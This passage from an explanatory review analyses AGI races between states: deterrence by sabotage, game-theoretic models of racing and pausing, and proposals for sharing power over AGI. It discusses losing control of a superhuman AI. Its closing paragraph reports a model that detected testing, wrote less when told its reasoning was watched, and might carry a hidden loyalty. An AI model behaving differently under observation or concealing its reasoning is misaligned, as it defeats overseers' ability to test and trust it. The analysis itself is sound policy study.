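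However, the threat has to be very reliable to work. Suppose a bidder for dominance gives up 10 to make the attempt, gets 100 if it succeeds, and would succeed half the time if nobody interfered. Without any threat, the expected net gain is 40. Sabotage removes that gain only if the rival has more than an 80% chance of stopping the bid. If the rival has a 90% chance each of noticing the bid in time, being willing to act, and acting successfully, its combined chance is only 73%, and the bid is still worth making. A threat of further retaliation would help, but it would also add to the danger.

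Many critics doubt that states could meet these conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite several, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead set out to identify the changes MAIM would need.

#### Could rivals see a bid for dominance coming?

A data centre large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that satellites could easily observe a huge government project in the American desert, and they propose that states make their data centres more transparent to one another. But satellites can show only how large a building is, not what its computers are doing. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to track progress towards AGI precisely. A government with poor information might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous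 one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that for MAIM to work, security at the main AI projects would also have to be good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the projects and sabotage them. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level, or stay there as methods of attack and defence improved. Governments might also be too slow to develop the means of sabotage. According to the paper, they could probably disrupt large training runs fairly easily, so MAIM would be more promising if dangerous AI continued to require such runs.

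#### What would count as a bid for dominance?

Everyone can recognise the use of a nuclear weapon, but AI improves gradually, and the same model may serve both business and the army. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes AI that helps human researchers from AI research that runs without them, and treats the second as a path to a monopoly on power. It also proposes that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, which would reduce misunderstandings but does not settle where the line should be. A laboratory could go from automating 90% of its research to automating 95% without a rival noticing.

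A precise line also has disadvantages. Mueller observes that a rival can safely go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the rival further away. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to decide, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats. If B announced a line and did nothing when A crossed it, A would have less reason to believe the next warning.

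#### Could a rival disable a project spread over many sites?

A country with dozens of large data centres could lose several and continue developing AI. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Even if Washington wanted to reassure Beijing by leaving the industry vulnerable, it would have to coordinate this among many private companies. China's industry, which he describes as more centrally controlled, might be easier to disable. In that case the United States could stop a Chinese bid more reliably than China could stop an American one, and deterrence would not be mutual.

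Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue more convincingly against fortification than against dispersal. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it. They add that rivals could threaten targets outside the AI industry. This would work against a dispersed project too, but it is the response most likely to start a war.

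One proposal is for states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Powell's mechanism shows why such an agreement might be needed. If A starts to build a bunker for its AI, B knows that its power to stop A will fall sharply on the day the bunker opens. B therefore has its strongest reason to attack while A is still building.

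#### Would sabotage stay limited?

MAIM depends on states being able to stop a rival's project without starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states may lose the options that allow this. Better surveillance, made possible by AI, could make covert sabotage impossible, and projects could become very resistant to cyberattack. States would then be able to threaten only missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

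Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to limit the damage by placing data centres far from cities and using physical attacks only as a last resort. But Mueller notes that a country can make retaliation seem more likely by placing possible targets near its own population. Remote data centres would therefore save lives in an attack but also make attacking look safer. For MAIM this is partly an advantage, because a threat works as a deterrent only if someone might dare to carry it out.

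Covert sabotage also makes it hard to know whom to blame. If A's training run fails, the cause might be an ordinary fault, a criminal, China, Russia or a competing company. A might retaliate against the wrong country, or do nothing and so encourage more sabotage. Mueller offers the partial reassurance that attacks small enough to hide usually achieve less.

The leader also can't easily deter sabotage by threatening to damage the follower's AI project. A country that is losing the race may welcome an exchange in which both projects suffer, because the leader has more to lose. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. This imbalance makes the follower's threat of sabotage more believable, which MAIM depends on, but it also means that the leader would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind to protect its project.

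#### How long could the threat hold?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect MAIM to postpone superintelligence, so its threat of sabotage would have to keep deterring every new project. If the arrangement had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, the chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years would be about a third.

The effort could itself become a reason for war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower feared that if the United States had to bear the cost indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment. The United States chose to keep paying for deterrence. Governments that relied on MAIM would face the same choice, unless they used the delay to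 build institutions that made their promises believable.

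## How does the prospect of dominance change the incentive to race?

If the winner of an AGI race could dominate the loser, each side has more to gain by winning and more to lose by coming second, so both try harder. An offer to share the profits also does less to hold them back. But the prospect of dominance could also make the race so dangerous that a selfish country would rather stay out of it, as long as its rival did too. Simple mathematical models show how these effects work, although many of their results depend on payoffs the modellers chose.

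### How much racing would profit-sharing prevent?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two equally capable countries race for a money prize, *M*. The winner also gains *K* from ruling the loser, and the loser loses *L* from being ruled. Before the race, each country promises to give the other a share *s* of *M* if it wins, and both think the winner will keep this promise with probability *q*.

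The winner can then expect *M*(1 − *qs*) + *K*, and the loser *qsM* − *L*. The prize spread is the difference, *M*(1 − 2*qs*) + *K* + *L*. The 2 appears because each unit the winner hands over lowers the winner's payoff by one unit and raises the loser's by the same amount.

To get from the spread to effort, assume that each country's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If both spend *x*, one more unit raises a country's chance by about 1/(4*x*). The extra unit is worth spending as long as this gain, multiplied by the spread, is more than 1, so each country stops at a quarter of the spread. With *M* = 100, *K* = 40 and *L* = 60, this gives:

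| Promise to the loser | Effort by each country if only money is at stake | Effort by each country if control is at stake too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 50 |
| Half the money, but the winner pays only one time in five | 20 | 45 |
| Half the money, and the winner always pays | 0 | 25 |

A trusted agreement to split the money equally ends the race when only money is at stake. If control over rivals is also at stake, each country still spends 25 under that agreement, as much as it would in a race for money alone with no sharing.

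Without sharing, racing leaves both sides with an expected payoff of −10. Each has an even chance of getting 140 or −60, which averages 40, but spends 50 on the race. Neither can do better by stopping alone, because it would then be certain to lose and get −60.

Effort would be higher still if the country that tried hardest always won. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. On average, the two countries' combined effort would equal the whole spread, or 100 each without sharing. Each would then expect a payoff of −60, no better than if it had given up at the start. A real race probably lies between these cases, since effort and luck would both affect who wins.

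The winner would have to give the loser all the money, and be certain to pay, to remove the spread. The winner would then have only the 40 from ruling, and the loser would have 100 minus 60, also 40. If *K* and *L* added up to more than *M*, even all the money would not be enough.

Dominance also lowers *q*, because nobody could force such a strong winner to keep a promise. The prospect of control therefore widens the spread and weakens the main tool for narrowing it. Both effects are smaller if dominance is unlikely, as the short leads in AI so far suggest it may be. If both countries thought the winner had only a 10% chance of gaining control, *K* and *L* would add 10 to the spread instead of 100. A trusted equal split would then cut each country's effort from 27.5 to 2.5.

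The formula for the spread holds whatever the numbers are, but the amounts of effort depend on those numbers and on how effort affects the chance of winning. For example, if one country's effort counted for four times as much as the other's, each would spend 32 instead of 50, because the weaker country would have less hope of winning and the stronger one would be less afraid of losing. Nobody has measured *K* or *L*, and a government might refuse to express them in money.

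### How enmity lowers safety

Teams in an AI race can try harder by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a level of capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

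A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team gives up safety until the better chance of winning is no longer worth the added danger. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Here *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The formula applies when μ is less than *en*, and otherwise every team takes full precautions. With two teams and a μ of 1, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

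| What the teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every case, though by very different amounts. Information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the risk too. With five teams, an *e* of 1 and no information, it rises from 50% to 80%.

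Armstrong and colleagues do not say where enmity comes from, but the prospect of being ruled is an obvious source. In their model, enmity (*e*) is the prize spread divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. In the earlier illustration, winning was worth 140 and losing −60. If the country thinks being ruled is as bad as a disaster, a disaster is also worth −60, and *e* is 200 divided by 200, or 1. A trusted equal split of the money changes the value of winning to 90 and of losing to −10, so *e* falls to 100 divided by 150, or two-thirds. In the case with no information, this would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 25%.

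The model does not cover values of *e* above 1, which would mean that a team preferred disaster to a rival's victory. Some officials might have that preference if they took "Better dead than Red" literally. The model also leaves out agreements to stop, so one team always builds the AI.

### When would both countries rather pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states competing to develop superintelligence. Each state can either pause and take every precaution, or race, which is faster but carries a 15% chance of losing control of the AI if that state wins.

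Pausing does not remove the prize in this model. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence first, but safely. The pause is therefore more like a safety delay than a permanent ban, and each state still has to accept that the other might win.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and losing control of the AI harms both states by *C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, ranges from 0, when it makes no difference who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything. *C* can be much larger than 1, since the harm from human extinction could far exceed the benefit of any victory.

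Roussel and colleagues find that the states can be in any of four "worlds". The table's ranges follow from the preprint's formulas for two equally capable states and assume that capability and speed largely decide who wins.

| World | What the states do | *C* if *W* = 1 | *C* if *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
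| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and pausing is best whatever the other does | Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur between equals | Does not occur between equals |

When the winner's advantage is smaller, a pause is possible even if a catastrophe would do less harm. (The preprint's text cites the wrong chart for this comparison, but the formulas are clear.) The Trust world, in which each state would pause if the other did but neither wants to pause alone, is large because a state that races wins about 82% of the time against an equal rival that pauses.

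Subversion occurs only in an unequal race, where a clear lead can make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If *W* is 1 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and avoids the danger of racing. The follower races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning.

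These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the surveys did not measure the risk from racing compared with pausing, which is the input the model requires. The 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, because in the model, any safety a state gives up makes it faster.

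Raising the risk from 5% to 30% moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. When *W* is 1, the level of *C* above which a mutual pause is stable falls from 2.9 to 0.6, because greater danger makes an agreement more attractive. But the level of *C* at which a state should pause even if its rival races rises from 5.2 to 21, because the greater speed that comes with the danger puts a state that pauses alone at a greater disadvantage.

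The incentive to race also depends on how much chance affects who wins. One variable in Roussel and colleagues' model measures this. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins. Doubling the variable lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8, about as much as reducing *W* to 0.7 does, because cutting corners then brings a smaller advantage.

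The condition for a mutual pause resembles the one for safety in *Racing to the precipice*. For two equal states facing the original 15% risk, the gap in value between winning and catastrophe must be at least 2.6 times the gap between winning and losing. The countries in the earlier illustration, if racing for money alone, could sustain a pause as long as they valued a catastrophe at −159 or worse. With control also at stake, they would have to value it at −378 or worse. A trusted equal split of the money would bring the threshold back to −169. The prospect of dominance therefore makes a pause harder to sustain unless it also makes a catastrophe seem much worse or more likely.

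Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume, because more governments and citizens now worry about losing control of AI. They point to more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and to 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but it does not show how any government weighs a catastrophe against defeat. Officials who warn that nothing would matter if a rival won are also raising *W*.

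### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier conclusion, because it models a race that is already under way, in which each side expects the other to finish if it doesn't. Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, a safe AGI is worth 5 to whoever deploys it first, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each side. The AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, whoever deploys it. The side that deploys first can expect 4.5 from success, minus 10 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for the cost of deployment, or −6.5. The side that waits gets nothing from its rival's success and runs the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect −10.

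Deploying first is therefore better by 3.5, although it has a negative expected value. If each side's loss from a catastrophe were 200, the two figures would be −16.5 and −20, still 3.5 apart. The loss from catastrophe cancels out because each side suffers it whoever deploys. The "suicide region" is the paper's name for the range of AGI values at which a country deploys at an expected loss because letting its rival deploy would be worse. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

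The model leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which would give both sides 0 rather than −6.5 or −10. The paper contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to race at all. They can reach a stable agreement not to race if the harm from losing control is larger than the advantage of being first. The suicide region is thus a danger in the last stage of a race, and a reason to make agreements before then.

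The harm from a catastrophe also cancels out only if both sides' AI is equally safe. If a country thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80% chance, waiting is worth −20 and the advantage of deploying first rises from 3.5 to 13.5. The paper calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". Countries that fear catastrophe most may then race hardest if each thinks it is more careful than its rival. But if the country in this example thought its rival's AI had a 95% chance of being safe, waiting would be worth −5, and it would do better to let the rival go first.

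The paper describes the loser as losing its sovereignty, but its equations treat the prize as market value, which the two sides can share. An equal split therefore removes the advantage of being first and closes the suicide region. Adding control to the prize changes this result. If the loser gets a share *S* of the market value *V*, and the AGI is safe with probability π, the advantage of deploying first becomes π[(1 − 2*S*)*V* + *K* + *L*] minus the cost of deployment. The bracketed term is the prize spread from the earlier illustration when the winner is certain to keep its promise.

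If *V* is 100, *K* is 40, *L* is 60 and the market value is split equally, a country would gain 89 by deploying first instead of second. If each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, deploying would be worth −20 and waiting −109. The country would therefore deploy at an expected loss, even though it had agreed to share the money equally and trusted its rival to do the same. To remove the advantage, the side that deployed first would have to give away more than 99% of the market value.

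The paper's other remedy is to make each developer deposit a large sum, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. In a winner-takes-all race, the deposit would have to be twice what each side would lose in a global catastrophe to align each developer's interests with society's. As the paper acknowledges, nobody could deposit that much, and a leader might give up a smaller sum in exchange for total dominance. The remedy also works only if the winner cannot control the authority holding the deposit.

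### Does the prospect of dominance undercut the case for racing?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the racers' own beliefs give them reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a racing state would have to overcome three dangers, and even the likely winner should prefer mutual restraint.

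The first danger is a preventive attack by a rival that expects to lose its independence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a huge project would be hard to conceal.
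- China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

Spying by a rival is also a problem for the leader, because the rival keeps up if it works and has more reason to attack if it fails. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game can show that players are tempted to attack, but they don't face the consequences that a government would. A race might also make existing disputes more dangerous, and Rendall and colleagues think it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

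Another danger is that the leader loses control of its AI. The leader can gain a decisive advantage only if its AI is far better than both its rivals' AI and their armies, which probably requires extremely fast progress. That would leave little time to test whether methods that control one system still work on a much more capable one. An AI that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it.

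A state that avoided war and kept control of its AI would still risk a coup by the few people in charge of the system. An American project meant to save democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States, in which case most Americans would suffer *L* even though their country had won the race.

The argument is strong against anyone who mentions dominance only as a reason to hurry, but it does not show that the dangers outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. And if AGI would bring dominance, racing is more dangerous, but winning is also more valuable and losing is worse. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still prefer a 5% risk of catastrophe to a 50% risk of foreign rule.

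#### From prisoner's dilemma to trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their objections change the game by revising the racers' payoff table, described earlier, in three steps. The numbers below are what one country gets in each situation.

| View of the race | It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
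| After adding the dangers of racing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows describe a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The last row describes a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does and race if the other races.

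For the first revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that teaching AI to do what its developers intend would not remove every danger. People could still misuse the AI, rivals could still start a preventive war, and competition could still push countries to hand more and more decisions to machines. Laws and treaties take time, and AI cannot speed them up much. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI both to study and to help with their work, but this reply does not address the objection about laws and treaties.

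These dangers make racing worse for everyone, but it is still each country's best choice. With doubts about dominance, shown in the third row, racing is still never the worse choice. A country gets 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back, and it does better by racing against a rival that races. Only the last revision makes holding back the better response to a rival that holds back. That revision rests on a judgement that cooperation would bring large benefits, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

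Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have taken their doubts about dominance further. If the winner may not be able to dominate, losing is less terrible, but they leave the payoff for holding back while the rival races at 0. If that payoff were above 1 in the third row, a country would do better by holding back even if its rival raced.

#### How much trust would be enough?

Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one in nine, which supports their claim that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

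That figure depends entirely on the chosen payoffs. With the numbers in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last row, holding back makes sense for a country only if it is more than 33% confident that its rival will too. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the threshold rises to about 93% if a country that holds back alone falls under foreign rule and values that outcome at −100 instead of 0. All three versions are trust dilemmas that rank the four outcomes in the same order. That ranking is enough to establish that restraint can be stable, but not how much trust it requires.

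A large enough *K* can change the order. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek only security, so a lone racer places no value on ruling itself. If a country valued ruling at more than 8 in their example, racing alone would be worth more than 10 to it, and it would race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. A country with a *K* of 0 would still have to worry that its rival's might be higher.

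#### What if the rival races anyway?

In both trust dilemmas, a country does better by racing if the other side is certain to race, because it then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman show how this can lead a state to accept a risk of human extinction. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and that this would be as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk. It would hold back only if something, such as reliable inspections, brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

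Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think this case is unrealistic because they expect one side's restraint to make the other less likely to race. Their last row shows how much this influence could matter. If a rival has a 30% chance of holding back whatever the country does, racing is worth 1.6 and holding back 1.5. If racing would cut the rival's chance of holding back to 10%, racing is worth only 1.2, so holding back becomes the better choice.

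One government's restraint can encourage restraint in a rival only if the rival can see it and has time to respond. A government that suspects a secret project, or expects the race to end within months, may decide that its example would influence nobody. It would then have a selfish reason to hold back only if it thought a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, in an equal race where the winner takes everything, losing control of AI would have to be about nine times as bad as winning is good.

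## Could power over AGI be shared before anyone wins?

Rivals could try to settle who will control AGI while none of them can yet dominate the others. Any plan has to make ruling (*K*) and being ruled (*L*) less likely, instead of only dividing the money (*M*), and it has to still bind a party that later pulls ahead.

A plan to share power over AGI has to keep working once somebody is far ahead, because nobody could dominate before then. The others can restrain a leader only if they still hold something it cannot take from them or do without, such as essential machines, a working copy of the model or a way to switch it off.

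### A joint project with weighted votes

One way to share power is for countries to build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes to copy Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it thought a shared one would be a better propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system.

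Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, so the United States started with 60.1%. Its share could never fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed it a veto. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. The European members had about 31% between them, so they could block such a decision if they stayed united. But for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

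Intelsat's members shared real power over its satellites, but none of them could have used the satellites to rule the others. When the United States agreed to give up votes later, everyone also expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up votes if it expects AGI to increase its dominance.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI" in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most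 decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision, and so could any four founders together.

These votes may protect the smaller members less than they seem to. Companies could buy up to 23% of the project but could not vote. If they bought all of it, and votes followed ownership, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only check left would be the consent of six founders, which Forethought's draft treaty does not require. The draft also counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself.

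The plan's physical safeguards look stronger. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock the model unless six founders agreed. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory, the other eight founders could switch them off and, if the encryption worked as planned, still run the model. That would reduce *L* for the members, because they would not lose everything if the United States broke the promise.

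But the United States could prepare for the break. Inspectors can count chips and test switches, but a model normally has to be unlocked while it runs, so engineers at an American site might be able to copy it. They might also disable the switches, or a separate American project might go ahead in secret. The Netherlands and Japan could respond by refusing to sell chipmaking equipment, though this would have little immediate effect on a leader that already had enough chips. Forethought's 2025 report leaves open whether anyone could enforce the rules against a member with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

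The timetable adds to this problem. The draft treaty is interim, and the members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated as American dominance was weakening, but the members of an AGI project might have to renegotiate when American dominance was at its greatest.

A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised a different objection, that a project with several member countries could hardly keep its technology from spreading. Leaks would make misuse by criminals or terrorists more likely, but they would also make it harder for one member to dominate the others.

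### Should democracies lead first and share later?

The founding members in Forethought's proposal are all democracies, as are the members of the coalition that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's coalition would secure its supply of chips, limit its adversaries' access to them, and gain military superiority before sharing the benefits of AI. He hopes that even these adversaries would eventually prefer a share of the benefits to competing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman, too, has said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

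One argument for such a coalition is that a few allies can agree faster than the whole world. If its AI became dangerous, a coalition far ahead of everyone else could also stop for a few months without losing its lead. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy is, because each member would fear the others and demand checks on their power.

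Suppose one democratic leader in ten would like to rule the world. A country that builds AGI alone then has a 10% chance of being led by such a person. If nine leaders had equal votes and their ambitions were unrelated, the chance that at least five of them wanted to rule the world would be less than one in a thousand. But the votes in Forethought's plan are far from equal, and only the American president's ambitions matter for decisions that need just a simple majority.

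The argument is weaker still for countries outside the coalition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that someone might think an American victory morally desirable because liberal democracies would either leave other states largely alone or spread liberal democracy. For the Chinese government, the spread of liberal democracy is *L*. Sharing medicines and profits with outsiders divides *M* but gives them no veto over how the coalition's members use their military superiority.

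Besides money, Forethought's proposal would offer countries that stop training frontier models a commitment that members will not use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Members could check whether the countries had stopped, but the countries would have no comparable way to check the members' intentions, and members could break the commitment once they were strong enough. The proposal would also let China join as a non-founding member and buy shares and votes, but four-ninths of the founders or the United States alone could still outvote or block it on major decisions.

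Suppose the coalition offers an outside country benefits worth 10 if it gives up its AGI project, and the country counts being ruled as a loss of 100. The country gains by accepting only if giving up the project adds less than ten percentage points to its risk of being ruled. A small country that could never have won the race loses almost no protection by accepting. China might lose a great deal, so the offer is least likely to persuade China, whose restraint matters most.

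Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. The coalition might therefore provoke the preventive attack that a lead was supposed to make less likely.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies could also avoid the last stage of a race by joining whoever is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to later agreements, but wrote that the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better than even chance of success within two years.

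This would leave more time for safety, since the leader would have one fewer rival. It would do little about *K* and *L*. OpenAI would give up its position without automatically gaining a vote in the other project, and everyone else would face a stronger leader. The promise would reduce the risk of domination only if OpenAI demanded checks on the leader's power in return for its help.

OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the conditions were met. Outsiders could see whether it had stopped training its own models, but if it hadn't, it could claim that the other project was too careless or still too far from AGI. Competition law might prevent the two projects from combining efforts, and a government might refuse to let an American company help a foreign one.

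80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's earlier charter, by contrast, a rival's progress could be a reason to stop. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because the charter covers only careful rivals.

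### Sharing access and staying close

A leader could share its models without sharing the decisions about them. Forethought's plan would give countries in good standing cheap but restricted access over the internet. This mostly divides *M*, since the supplier can end access at any time. A country with its own copy of the model and enough chips to run it is much safer, because nobody can switch them off from abroad.

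Even that country would need new copies as the technology improved. The leader could break the agreement by keeping its best model for internal use, and its partners could not easily tell, because they would have nothing to compare their copy with. Shared computing power is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips. A country with chips on its own territory can also keep them after a dispute.

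If a DSA depends on how far ahead the leader is, rivals could also agree to stay close in capability. This would reduce *K* and *L* directly, because each side could still defend itself. Neither would hold a veto over the other. The leader would have to hand over improvements in small steps, and each side would need inspectors who could see the other's unreleased models.

But closeness has disadvantages. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions. A leader could also stop the transfers just as its AI began to speed up its research, and get far ahead before the other side caught up. The present American government is unlikely to agree to transfers anyway. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China.

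### A verified halt

A halt on building AGI would prevent anyone from using it to rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries halt the development of superintelligence until they can build it safely, and includes the full text of an example treaty. While it lasted, this halt would protect every country, including those too weak to take part in a race. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose only part of *M*.

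The proposal openly accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might reveal sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer losses. A government that wanted to rule others would also have to give up *K* for as long as the halt lasted.

Each major AI power would have a veto in practice, since any of them could end the halt by starting again. The others would need to find out in time to respond. Suppose a country that broke the agreement would need 12 months to gain a DSA and inspectors would notice after three. The others would have nine months to resume their own work or threaten the project. If better algorithms cut the 12 months to four, they would have only one month. The agreement would therefore need to set tighter limits as algorithms improved, and to cover research as well as large data centres.

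The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this problem with the one faced by the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips, which is much more intrusive than counting missiles from above. A complete halt would still be easier to check than a limit on how fast AI improves itself, because inspectors would only have to detect forbidden work, not measure its speed.

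Support for a halt or slowdown usually depends on others taking part. In a July 2026 letter described by Fortune (2026), AI company employees called for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's similar view that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree.

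### AI that refuses to help anyone seize power

Rivals might worry less about who wins if the winner's AI would not help the winner rule them. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would decide by a two-thirds majority what rules to train the AI to follow, and these rules should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. If the training worked, the AI would not help a president prepare a coup or disarm a rival, so *K* and *L* would both fall, even for countries outside the project.

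Rivals could test the model and inspect its training, but tests can mislead. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers who examined OpenAI's Astra model found that about half the time, it detected that they were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. A model with a secret loyalty might behave well until the right person gave it an order.

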